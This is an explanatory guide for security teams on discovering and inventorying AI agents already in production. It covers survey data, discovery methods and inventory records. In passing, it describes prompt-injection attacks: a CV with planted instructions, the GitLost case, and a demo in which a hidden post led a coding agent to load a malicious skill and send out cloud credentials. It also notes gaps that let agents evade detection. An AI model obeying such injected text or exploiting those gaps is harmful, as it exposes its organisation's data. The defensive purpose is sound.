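# Securing AI agents that are already in production and were designed by someone else

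## Why security teams meet AI agents after they are running

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, toward a goal. A company's security team would normally examine software with that much freedom before anyone relied on it, but the team often first encounters an agent when it is already doing real work. Someone else designed the agent, and there may be no record of how it works or even that it exists.

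In a hypothetical human resources department with more job applications than it can read, an employee uses a platform the company already pays for to set up an agent that reads each CV and sends the hiring manager a summary. The agent is working that same afternoon. Some weeks later, a colleague connects a general-purpose scripting tool because a few applicants send files in odd formats. The security team learns about the agent the following quarter, when someone asks why a service account is reading the recruitment mailbox at night. The scripting tool weakness comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation*, where such a tool gives a CV-summarising agent a way, unknown to the agent's makers, to send sensitive data out of the company.

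This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as the mailbox, message sender and scripting tool here, or a database query or payment interface elsewhere. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and context, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. The service account is a machine credential, meaning a key, token or account that software uses to prove its identity. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or contact with its access. The CV agent's reach grew when the colleague connected the scripting tool, although its purpose stayed the same.

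The CVs come from strangers, so each one crosses a trust boundary on its way to the model. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. This boundary matters more than it would in a conventional program because a language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model treats as an instruction, even though whoever wrote it has no authority to give one. An applicant could put such text in a CV, and the agent might act on it with the company's credentials.

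An unmodelled deployment is an agent that does real work but for which nobody made a threat model before launch. It may or may not appear in the registry, the list of agents that the organisation has approved. An agent that is running but is not in the registry is an unregistered agent, which the industry often calls a "shadow agent". An agent can be both unmodelled and unregistered, but a vendor's assistant can also be bought and registered without anyone making a threat model for it. The inventory is a separate record of the agents that someone has actually found running, with their owners, purposes, credentials, tools and data.

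### What a threat model would have supplied

A threat model is a structured account of what a system does, what could go wrong, what its owners do about it and whether that is enough. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises threat modelling around these four questions.

The usual answer to "What are we working on?" is a data flow diagram, which shows the processes, data stores and outside parties in a system, with arrows for the data that moves between them and lines where it crosses a trust boundary. *How do we model threats?*, in the developer documentation of the Stellar payment network, also calls for a written description of the use case and for the places where one system assumes that it can trust another.

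To answer "What can go wrong?", many teams check the diagram against STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (someone denies an action and nobody can prove they did it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from Shostack + Associates, gives a simple example in which anyone can connect to the interface and run commands without authentication.

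An organisation can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. "Did we do a good job?" started as a mechanical check that a diagram, some threats and some tickets existed. Shostack has since widened it to cover whether the work was effective and efficient.

An hour of threat modeling before launch would have made the CV agent considerably safer. The diagram has perhaps five boxes and a line marking the boundary where strangers' text comes in. The obvious threat behind that line is information disclosure. The department could have restricted the agent's messages to hiring managers' addresses, decided against a scripting tool, and written down why. Shostack counts a recorded decision not to do something as a useful product of threat modeling.

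When an agent is running before the security team sees it, most of the answer to "What are we working on?" is missing. There is no diagram, written purpose or list of trust assumptions. The "we" may be missing too. Shostack chose that pronoun because the team working on part of a system is best placed to deal with the threats to it, but the person who set up the CV agent may have left. Shostack also observes that systems under development have "change energy", meaning that people are already changing them, so a security change fits in with the other work, whereas the same proposal for software in maintenance looks like a random bug report.

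According to Shostack, early discovery saves money, while late discovery leaves fewer choices and leads to arguments about priority. He compares late discovery to concrete poured in the wrong place. The company could easily have refused the scripting tool in January, but by June recruiters depend on it. The security team also can't answer "Did we do a good job?" because nobody wrote down what the agent should do. If it sends a file to an outside address, the team can't tell whether that is a fault or something somebody wanted it to do.

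Shostack warns teams off the question "What are we building?" because it pulls them into analysing everything that already exists, which is the part they are least able to change. A security team that inherits an agent has to do that analysis, but it also has evidence of the agent's behaviour, which a design team lacks. A trace is the ordered record of one agent run, with its inputs, model calls, tool calls and results. From many traces, a team can learn a behaviour model, a description of what the agent usually does and how often. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* describes work that continues through the whole life of a system and informs decisions after deployment, so starting late is legitimate. A team can rebuild much of the missing model from a running agent, although starting late takes more work.

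### Four routes into production

Each kind of security review follows an event, such as a software release, a purchase, a request for an account, or a new contract. Agents get past review because people can start them without any of these events.

A business unit can build an AI agent on a low-code platform, where staff assemble it from menus and forms. *A New Risk Profile for a New Kind of System*, from the risk consultancy Kroll, describes how people without security training tend to grant permissions whose implications they don't understand, then put prototypes into production because no process exists to catch them. Software that engineers write goes through a code repository, a colleague's review and a release step, and security teams attach their checks to those steps. A low-code agent goes through none of those steps. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association,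 notes in its post *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) that making a new workflow in such an environment feels like assembling a shortcut. Staff are therefore unlikely to ask permission first.

A developer who installs an agent on a laptop doesn't need to go through the purchasing department if the program is free. The identity team isn't involved either, because the agent runs under the developer's own login and there is no new account for anyone to ask about. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, from the identity-management company Okta, gives the example of OpenClaw, which runs directly on an employee's machine, executes terminal commands, reads the file system, moves data between applications and keeps a long-term memory. Its actions look like the developer's own to most of the systems it touches.

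Agents also arrive when vendors add them to software that the customer bought years ago. The customer reviewed the product when buying it, and a new feature brings no new contract to review. Salesforce, for example, has kept extending its agent products into regulated sectors such as healthcare, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Some of these features are switched on by default. According to BRG's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026), customers cannot determine which agent took an action or what data it saw because of default-enabled features and shared API keys (secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to each other). Design documents for such an agent probably exist, but the vendor holds them.

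Some agents start as in-house pilots and become permanent. SecurityWeek's *Caught Off Guard*, a practitioner's column, says this usually happens when application owners and developers experiment with AI without the security team, some of the experiments show value, and the company moves those into production, again without the security team. *Shadow agents*, from DataRobot, which sells software for governing agents, says part of the problem is that teams have no threshold for telling when an experiment has become production use.

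tianpan.co's *Shadow Agents* (2026) explains why code review often fails to catch agents built in-house. Reviewers look for bugs, security holes and style faults in the changed lines. Three new lines that connect an existing service to a model and a tool may contain none of these, yet they turn an approved service into an agent. Its model calls and tool calls then look like the normal internal traffic of a service the company has already accepted.

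### Why people do not ask first

A security review can take weeks, while setting up an agent can take minutes. In a March 2026 survey of 492 knowledge workers and 292 executives, conducted by the research firm Apprize360 for Okta, 52% of the workers said they had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security. Of these, 80% said their own accounts were easier to use, 78% said their team already used the tool and thought it normal, and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. Only 6% had not known they needed approval, so more training about the rule would reach very few of them. The survey covered all AI tools, including chatbots, so it measures workers' willingness to bypass approval rather than the number of agents.

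*Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, conducted by Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security, in which 67.8% said that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment. It is easier to see a delay and who caused it than a breach that the review prevented. If managers judge a security team by the launches it holds up, the team has little reason to look for more agents to review. The authority to approve agents also mostly lies outside security, with chief information or technology officers signing off in 54.5% of cases and chief security officers in 15.8%. Still, the reported delays indicate that reviews do reach some agents before deployment.

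The third difficulty is ownership. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance ran for Zenity, a vendor of agent security. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer, from 34%, was between 26% and 50%. According to the report, no single department can oversee every agent, partly because 43% of organisations use four or more agent platforms and only 5% use one.

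When an agent has no owner, there is nobody to answer a security team's questions or switch it off. In the Cequence survey, companies had paused, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. According to SecureWorld, most of these pilots had real access and credentials that nobody cleaned up.

### How common it is

The most prominent figures on unregistered agents come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, at organisations of various sizes and locations. 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 65% had had at least one agent-related incident. In its announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) adds that 41% had made such discoveries several times. It also discloses that Token Security,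 which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, financed the project and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts handled the data.

Respondents found the unknown agents in internal automation and scripting environments (51%), language-model platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%), SaaS tools with built-in automation (40%) and workflows that developers had built (40%). These places fit the routes described above fairly well, though the list has no separate category for agents on laptops.

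The 82% figure includes any organisation that had discovered at least one agent or workflow "that security or IT did not previously know about", according to the Alliance's post on the shadow agent problem. One forgotten script with a model call in it would be enough. The press release said that enterprises have unknown agents in their environments, although the respondents were reporting agents they had already found. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), written for Token Security, went further and described agents that people had created entirely without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams, but a manager may still have approved an agent that security had not heard of.

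The Alliance treats the 68% and the 82% as a contradiction and a sign of misplaced confidence. At least half of the respondents must have given both answers (68 and 82 add up to 150), but the answers can be consistent for some of them, because a team that has just searched its systems and found three unknown agents has better grounds for confidence than a team that never looked. The report's own text is milder than the headlines. The passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* describes a gap between "operational visibility" and "complete governance assurance". In other words, a company may know most of its agents and still be unable to vouch for all of them, which seems to be the most that the two numbers can support.

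Respondents named data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%), incorrect or unintended actions in business processes (41%) and financial cost (35%) as consequences of incidents, and none reported zero impact. Since about a third of the sample had no incident, the question about impact must have gone only to those who had one. The 35% with financial costs are therefore about 23% of all respondents, whereas Simko writes that one in three enterprises reports financial losses.

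The slightly older Zenity survey drew 445 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Again, the sponsor paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In it, 54% of respondents reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, and 47% reported an incident involving an agent in the past year. The first figure groups companies with one unsanctioned agent together with those that have ninety. It also relies on respondents' estimates of how many agents they had not approved, which the least informed are least able to give. The increase from 47% to 65% can't be read as growth over a few months, because the samples and questionnaires differ.

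The Cequence survey also reports 65%, for organisations where an agent had acted outside its intended scope. That figure combines the 29% that had measurable harm with the 36% that caught the action before it did damage, so more than half of it consists of near misses.

Numbers of this kind are likely to be too high, partly because the sponsors sell products that address the problem and helped shape the questions. People who answer a survey on agent security are also more likely than others to have an experience to report. What appears to be the recruitment page for the Token survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, offers volunteers a prize draw and lists "shadow agents" as one of the survey's themes before the first question. It gives the survey's length as about 29 questions in five minutes, or roughly ten seconds each.

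Definitions of agents are also loose. Okta asked executives about agents that act without human intervention, but gave as examples Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot, which many people use as assistants that wait for a request. In a survey for another sponsor, Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance noted confusion over what counts as an autonomous agent.

In three of the surveys, many organisations could not account for all the AI they run: 82% in Token's, 54% in Zenity's, and 47% in Cequence's, who said they could not reliably list their agents. Confidence also exceeds verified control. Okta found that 90% of executives were confident in their visibility, while half of workers bypassed approval. In the Cequence survey, 94% trusted that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had limited that access to the task. All four vendors sell related products, so their surveys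 are not four independent sources. Still, only a very large bias could make a rare problem look this common, and the overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage. A count inside a single company would be stronger evidence than another opinion survey. Few such counts exist, but in one, a company that had approved 300 agents found 18,000.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), who have no security product to sell, studied agents from the builders' side in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. They did not ask whether security teams knew about the agents, so their study cannot confirm or refute the 82%.

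In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners named core technical performance as their top priority, 17% named compliance and 3% named governance. The interviewed teams said they put quality and correctness before security, which they got implicitly from design choices such as giving an agent read-only access. Yet 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. This is how even competent companies come to deploy agents without a threat model. The sample leans towards teams that had a success to describe and their employer's permission to describe it, which is the opposite of the bias in the vendors' surveys. Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat their percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

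### Is this ordinary unapproved software again?

Security teams have dealt with unapproved software for years. Staff sign up for file-sharing sites or web applications without asking, a practice known as shadow IT. Some writers see agents as a continuation of this problem. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, traces the risk to the access that agents inherit. Centric Consulting describes how that access became too broad before agents arrived: people copy permissions from one employee to the next, keep their old access when they change roles, and share files "temporarily" without ever reviewing the decision. SecurityWeek's columnist adds that large parts of any AI application sit on existing application and interface technology, so companies already own much of the security they need.

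Pan and colleagues' findings support the view that agents can be secured much like other software. In 16 of their 20 case studies, the agent follows a workflow that people defined in advance, and 68% of the surveyed agents take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. One agent, which prepares insurance approvals, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. A data flow diagram and STRIDE work on such a system much as they would on any other program. Narrow permissions, separate credentials for each system, logs, contract terms with vendors and an orderly shutdown at the end of a project also help for the same reasons they do elsewhere.

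Agents are already harder to find than other shadow IT. Security teams usually find shadow IT by looking for traffic to unapproved domains, but an agent inside an approved service produces no such traffic. According to tianpan.co, the risky event is now an action inside a system the company trusts, rather than a connection to one it doesn't.

The larger difference is that an agent can readily use permissions it doesn't need. If a conventional program has write access to a database it only needs to read, that access mostly goes unused, because the program makes only the calls its programmer wrote. An attacker would need a flaw in the code to exploit it. In an agent, the model chooses the calls at run time, so every permission is available on every run, and text from outside can influence its choice.

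O'Reilly describes a recent case called GitLost. Sasi Levi, a researcher at the security company Noma, said that earlier prompt injections had mostly manipulated what an agent said, while this one manipulated what the agent did with its permissions. The attack required no undiscovered software flaw. O'Reilly connects it with what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The CV agent had the first two from the start, and the colleague who wanted to convert odd file formats added the third.

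Centric Consulting concedes part of this when it says that agents make it easier to find badly protected information that used to be hard to find. A file that any of 5,000 employees could open, but none ever looked for, goes from a small risk to a larger one when an agent that searches everything for every question can reach it, even though no permission has changed.

Agents can also change without a software release, when someone edits the instructions or the vendor replaces the model. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep old models running because newer ones break their agents' workflows. A security team's review of a conventional program stays roughly valid until the next release, but the team may not know when an agent has changed.

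The sceptics are therefore mostly right about the remedies, and they are right about nearly everything when an agent follows a fixed sequence of steps. They are wrong when the model has real choice among tools. The reviewer then has to start from everything the agent can reach, rather than from its purpose, and subtract whatever the enforced controls rule out. What remains is the blast radius, the harm the agent could still do. For the CV agent, this means starting with the service account and the scripting tool, because nothing in the system limits the agent to summarising applications, even though that is what it does on most days.

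## The company that approved 300 agents and found 18,000: building an inventory

In August 2026, a Fortune 500 company that had approved 300 AI agents switched on agent discovery in the CrowdStrike security software already running on its computers. On the first day, the software listed 18,000 active agents. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened a conference keynote with the two numbers a few weeks later. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reported the case without naming the customer.

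Sentonas was launching Falcon Guardian, the product that counted the agents, so this is a vendor's figure from a sales presentation. The 18,000 included Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro, which developers use to write and run code. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the 17,700 agents beyond the approved 300 were shadow AI. The figure is a count rather than a survey answer, but its meaning depends on what CrowdStrike's software counts as one agent.

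### What counts as one agent

Suppose 1,000 developers each have Claude Code and Cursor on one laptop. At noon, each has Claude Code working in three project folders and Cursor open once. The company could report four different totals, even leaving aside any helper programs.

| If "agent" means | Total | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A product | 2 | Claude Code and Cursor |
| An installation | 2,000 | Each developer has both |
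| A running process | 4,000 | Each developer has four sessions open |
| An identity with its own credential | 0 | Both tools use the developer's login |

Vendors use different units. Microsoft's *Local agent discovery overview* defines an agent as a combination of a user, a device and an agent type, so Claude Code in 15 folders on one laptop is a single entry. CrowdStrike has published two counts for its whole customer base, more than 1,800 distinct AI applications and nearly 160 million installations of them.

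Identities don't correspond one-to-one with installations either. According to Microsoft's *Agent ID design patterns*, several copies of the same cloud agent can share one identity, while a coordinating agent can create a temporary identity for a single task and delete it afterwards. A count of identities can therefore be far below or far above the number of agents people would recognise as separate.

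The count also depends on whether dormant software is included. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, ran their own open-source detector on the first author's Windows workstation. Three AI tools were active, two more were installed but inactive, and another three had been uninstalled but had left folders behind. That one machine has three, five or eight agents, depending on which of these are counted. At five per machine, 3,600 similar workstations would have 18,000 agents.

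CrowdStrike's launch statement (2026) describes an inventory of "every running and dormant agent" but does not define what counts as one agent. If the 300 approvals were for products or projects and the 18,000 were installations, the difference between the two figures is not the number of unapproved agents. A single decision could then close much of the gap, because Guardian lets a company permit or forbid agents by type, according to its product description (CrowdStrike, 2026), so approving Cursor would cover every copy of it.

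Another of CrowdStrike's figures shows how little these totals have in common. In an investor briefing, the company cited unidentified outside research that put the ratio at roughly 90 agents per employee. At that rate, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far fewer than a Fortune 500 company normally has, so the two figures almost certainly count different things.

A security team should decide what counts as one agent before it starts counting. Microsoft's combination of user, device and agent type works well for laptops, because each entry has a person to ask and a machine to inspect. For agents in the cloud, one entry for each combination of agent design and permissions is more useful than one for each running copy.

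### Six places to look

**Platform catalogues.** A platform on which staff build agents keeps its own list of them. Agent records in Microsoft's security tools have fields for the creation time, the creator's account, the owners and the last person to change the agent. The CV agent from the previous section would probably appear in such a catalogue. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that imports agents from Amazon's and Google's platforms into Agent 365, its service for managing agents. Microsoft calls this list a registry, but it is closer to an inventory because it includes agents that nobody approved. Catalogues miss agents built on unconnected platforms, and scripts that run on someone's own machine.

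**Sign-in and token records.** An agent with its own machine credential leaves a record when it signs in. A list of the access tokens that staff have granted to outside services can also reveal agents that vendors host. It is hard to tell an agent from an ordinary program in these records. Microsoft's logs of requests to Graph, its interface to mail, files and other data, record an agent's requests as those of an application, or as those of a user if the agent has a user account. Analysts have to join these logs with the sign-in logs to identify which requests came from agents. An agent that uses an employee's login usually has no entry of its own.

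**Endpoint processes and configuration files.** Endpoints are the laptops, desktops and servers on which software runs. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that staff installed on their own machines in early 2026, is a good example of the traces to look for there. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026) and Okta's *Detecting OpenClaw* both describe them:

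- a package installed through npm or Homebrew, two common tools for installing software;
- a folder called `.openclaw` in the user's home directory, which holds the configuration;
- a background service that starts the agent with the computer;
- a running process with "openclaw" in its name or command.

Okta adds OpenClaw's default network ports, and images or containers in Docker, which packages software to run in isolation. A configuration folder shows only that someone set up OpenClaw at some point, while a process shows that it is running now.

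Because anyone can rename a file or program, Okta advises combining several traces. Its sample query for Macs counts matches and reports OpenClaw when the total exceeds two. A team should fix several weaknesses in the query before using it. Three matches of the same kind, such as three processes, are enough to pass the threshold. The query also counts background services but leaves them out of the total. And it searches only for the name "openclaw", although the project was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. CrowdStrike's removal tool also looks for a `.clawdbot` folder, which an early installation may have left.

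A search of laptops alone would also miss OpenClaw on servers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, from the security company Hunt.io, describes 17,470 instances reachable from the internet. Nearly all were on cloud or hosting services, and only about 47% used the default port. An internet scan like this would miss laptops behind a company firewall, so it can't show where most copies run. It does show that checking only the default port is not enough.

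Home-made agents are harder to find than products. On the workstation that Canale and Soulis studied, Claude Code left six kinds of evidence: a program identity, running commands, a network connection, installation records, configuration folders and a usage history. A short Python script that behaved like an agent left only a connection to a model provider and a command shell (a program that runs typed instructions).

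Searching for that behaviour directly can also flag harmless programs. Canale and Soulis tested this approach with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads. Three of the workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to an ordinary service, such as a package index, instead of a model provider. Two simple rules looked for a program that had an encrypted connection and had started a shell. Both flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Any rule that ignores the identity of the remote service must flag both an agent and its twin, or neither of them, because it receives the same input from each.

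The researchers' own detector also checks whether the remote service belongs to a model provider. It found all 12 agents in most of its five runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this score overstates the detector's performance, partly because they had corrected two of its rules after seeing results on the same tests. The finding that the simple rules failed is more reliable.

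Detection also depends on when a scan runs. In another test, an agent opened and closed its connection every few seconds, and the detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. At that rate, eight independent scans would catch the agent at least once about 98% of the time, so a team should combine findings over days instead of relying on one scan. The scans should also run at varied points in the agent's cycle. In ten earlier runs, they fell at nearly the same point, and the detector caught the agent in three of the five runs with a standard user's rights and in none of the five with an administrator's. Canale and Soulis traced the difference to timing rather than to the rights.

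Virtual machines hide agents from the host computer. The detector found no trace of an agent in WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine inside Windows. According to a later CrowdStrike release, the company's sensor can now run inside the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent.

**Network traffic to model providers.** A company's web proxy can record connections to known AI services, including some from programs that no endpoint catalogue lists. It usually can't identify which program on a laptop opened the connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they use the same provider. It also misses models that run entirely on the laptop, and traffic from laptops that are outside the company network and have no proxy client. Sending requests through a relay, a server that passes them on under another name, can also hide the provider.

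Some model providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so Canale and Soulis's detector identified connections to them from the domain names that Windows had recently looked up. Windows keeps those names for only a few minutes. In tests with four providers, the detector could not attribute any connection to a provider after 295 seconds, although the agents stayed connected for the full six minutes.

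OpenClaw is difficult to find this way. CrowdStrike checks for lookups of openclaw.ai, but visiting the project's website also triggers one. Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, doubts that network detection will work well without decrypting traffic, because OpenClaw has no central hub and connects to whichever services and models its user has chosen.

**Code and cloud scans.** A search of code repositories can find programs that import a model provider's library, which would catch the three-line changes that turn an existing service into an agent. It can also find project files that connect an agent to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Canale and Soulis's detector reads only the MCP files in a user's profile, so it misses those stored with a project. A scan of cloud accounts can find running services,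 stored model keys and agents that never run on a laptop. But a repository may contain an experiment that nobody runs, and neither scan covers a script that its author never uploaded.

**Asking staff** can reveal what an agent is for, which is hard to infer from technical traces. It may also uncover agents that run on personal accounts. Many staff will stay silent, though. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% said they had avoided revealing their use of AI at work. Staff are more likely to answer if the company promises not to punish disclosure and offers a quick route to approval. When Canale and Soulis's detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge, and the company could use that notice to ask what the agent is for.

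### Turning the lists into one inventory

The same agent can appear on several lists under different names. The CV agent might be "CV summary" in the platform catalogue and a service account in the sign-in log. A reviewer can merge these records if the catalogue entry names the service account. A shared credential, device or code repository is good evidence of a match. A similar name is weak evidence, because two departments might each create an "HR assistant".

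Some duplicates come from the identity system. Microsoft's *Agent identities* explains that an agent can have a second account, with a different ID, for systems that only accept user accounts. Each of these accounts belongs to exactly one agent, so the team can use that link to merge the two records. The team should list temporary identities under the template that created them, or a single busy agent could add hundreds of entries to the inventory.

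Canale and Soulis merge their evidence into one finding per tool and user, and keep each piece of evidence with the finding. Merges can be wrong, and a reviewer who can see the original evidence can separate two agents that software has joined by mistake. In an early run of their experiment, for example, the detector attached a test agent's MCP server to the AI coding agent running the experiment, which had indirectly started the server.

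The team then compares the inventory with the registry, a step official guidance also recommends. Agents only in the inventory are unregistered, and someone has to decide whether to approve them. An agent only in the registry may have been retired, or the search may have missed it. The team still needs to compare the details of agents on both lists, since an agent may have gained a tool or a credential after it was approved.

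The company can also use the registry to test its search. If discovery finds 240 of 300 approved agents that are known to be running, it misses a fifth of them. It probably misses a larger share of the unapproved agents, whose users had less reason to make them visible.

The inventory needs separate fields for "found" and "approved", because discovering an agent should not count as approving it. In CrowdStrike's keynote demonstration, Guardian found an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with the company's identity provider without any human involvement. This saves work and makes the agent easier to track, but nobody has yet decided that it should exist.

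An orphaned agent needs an owner, and the obvious people to ask first are its creator, its listed owners and the last person to change it. For an agent on a laptop, the person to ask is the device's user, and for one in a repository, the people who recently changed the code. Newer systems can collect a name in advance. Microsoft's *Agent service principals*, for example, says that agent identities require an assigned sponsor. That doesn't help with older service accounts, and a sponsor can also leave the company.

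If none of these people can answer, the team can trace who receives the agent's output and who pays for it. Hiring managers still receive the CV agent's summaries, for example, and some department pays for the platform. A manager who relies on the agent can become its owner or agree to shut it down. Until someone accepts responsibility, the security team should record one of its own members as the temporary owner and set a deadline for settling the agent's ownership.

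### What to record

Microsoft's record for a local agent includes its name, version, process, device and user, when it was first seen and last updated, its auto-approve status and its MCP servers, according to *Discover local AI agents*. Software can collect all of these, but it can't establish an agent's purpose or who accepts responsibility for it, so a useful record also has fields that people fill in.

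| Field | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Identity | One stable ID, plus the names and IDs the agent has on other lists |
| Owner | A person who can answer questions and switch the agent off, and a deputy |
| Purpose | The task, who uses the result and what the agent should not do |
| Location | The device, platform or cloud account, and the vendor if there is one |
| Model and instructions | The model, its provider and version, and where the instructions are kept |
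| Credentials | Each key, token or account, and whether it belongs to the agent or a person |
| Tools and data | What the agent can call, read and change, and which actions need approval |
| Outside input | Any emails, files, web pages or messages from people outside the company |
| Status | Approved, under review, refused or retired, with the name of the person who decided |
| Evidence | The source of each finding, how certain it is, and when the agent was first and last seen |

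At first, the credentials field should list only which credentials the agent holds. Working out everything they give access to takes longer, as the next section shows. The secrets themselves don't belong in the inventory, because a list of every agent's keys would attract attackers.

An AI bill of materials adds each agent's components to the inventory. Software companies use bills of materials to list the libraries in a program. The AI version also lists the model and its version, any known training data, and the plugins, MCP servers and skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) that the agent uses.

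The main benefit of a bill of materials is that the team can search for agents by component. In another of CrowdStrike's controlled demonstrations, a hidden instruction in an online discussion told an engineer's Claude Code agent to load a malicious skill and send out cloud credentials. CrowdStrike's sensor blocked the transfer, and a query then found 12 agents that had used the same skill. Without a record of components, the team would have had to examine agents one by one. Since an agent can load new skills while running, a bill of materials made at launch will gradually become incomplete, so the team needs to update it from configuration files and traces.

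### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

Two overlapping lists can give a rough estimate of how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

As an invented example, suppose that endpoint data finds 400 agents, sign-in records find 300, and 120 agents appear in both. Endpoint data has found 120 of the 300 agents in the sign-in records, or 40%. If it finds the same share of all agents, then its 400 agents are 40% of the total:

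400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different agents, so an estimated 420 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list makes an agent neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. But some agents are hidden from both, which makes the estimate too low. For example, a script that runs for a few seconds inside a virtual machine, using a personal key, may leave no trace in either source. If the company had 500 such agents in addition to the estimated 1,000, the three input numbers would be the same, and the estimate would still be 1,000 when the true number was 1,500.

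Missed matches make the estimate too high. If 40 agents appear on both lists under different names and nobody notices, correcting the overlap to 160 lowers the estimate to 400 × 300 / 160 = 750. The two lists then contain 540 different agents, which leaves 210 unseen, half the earlier figure. Merging duplicates carefully can change the estimate more than another scan would.

These two sources can also overlap too little because they tend to detect different kinds of agents. Endpoint data is good for finding laptop agents that borrow a person's login, while sign-in records are good for finding cloud agents with their own accounts. A small overlap may reflect this difference rather than many unseen agents, in which case the estimate will again be too high. It is safer to make separate estimates for groups that both methods could find, such as agents that run on company laptops and have their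 own credentials.

The company can check the estimate against a third list. The example implies that it has found 58% of its agents, so if a code scan turns up 100 agents, about 58 should already be in the inventory. If only 30 are, the real total is probably well above 1,000, provided the team hasn't missed matches between the scan and the inventory. The estimate is good enough for deciding whether to keep searching, but too unreliable to report as a count.

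### Keeping the inventory current

An inventory can become outdated within days. Ullrich wrote on 3 February 2026 that OpenClaw had been introduced the week before. By the next day, CrowdStrike was reporting that the project had more than 150,000 stars (a rough measure of interest) on the code-hosting site GitHub. A company that finished a careful inventory in mid-January would have had no entry for OpenClaw, and perhaps no search that could find it.

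The searches also go out of date. Canale and Soulis's detector once reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent on a machine that did not have it, because a component of the VS Code editor had started using the same folder. Someone has to keep testing the search rules on machines whose contents are known.

Agents can also add to the inventory on their own, by writing scripts, scheduling tasks or setting up further agents. Canale and Soulis describe this with a simple model, in which the number of unapproved items next month is

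X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρ A(t)

Here X is the number of items and A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, each of whom creates ρ new items a month. The company retires a share δ of the items each month. A share φ of the items are agents, and each agent creates σ more items a month. If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially. The researchers know of no measurement of σ, so the model can't predict what will happen in any particular company. It does show that listing agents has no effect on the total unless the company also retires those it doesn't need.

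A new credential, permission, tool or model should trigger an update at once, as should edited instructions or an owner's departure. Most of these changes leave a record in another system, such as the identity system or the personnel database, which can alert the security team automatically. Someone also has to read vendors' release notes regularly for new agent features. An agent that hasn't appeared for 30 days needs attention too, because it may be idle with a working credential or have moved somewhere the search doesn't cover.

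People still have to make decisions when updates are automatic. Microsoft uses Agent 365 on its own workforce, and its IT, security, identity, product and business teams meet every week to look at the same information. Garima Tiwari, a product manager there, said she had expected the technology to be the hardest part, but establishing this weekly routine was harder (Paoli, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work*).

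## Salesloft Drift, 2025: finding out what a connected chat agent could reach

A company that knows which credentials an agent holds still has to work out what those credentials give access to. In August 2025, hundreds of companies had to do this quickly for Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Attackers had stolen the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems and were using them to copy records out of Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales contacts and support requests.

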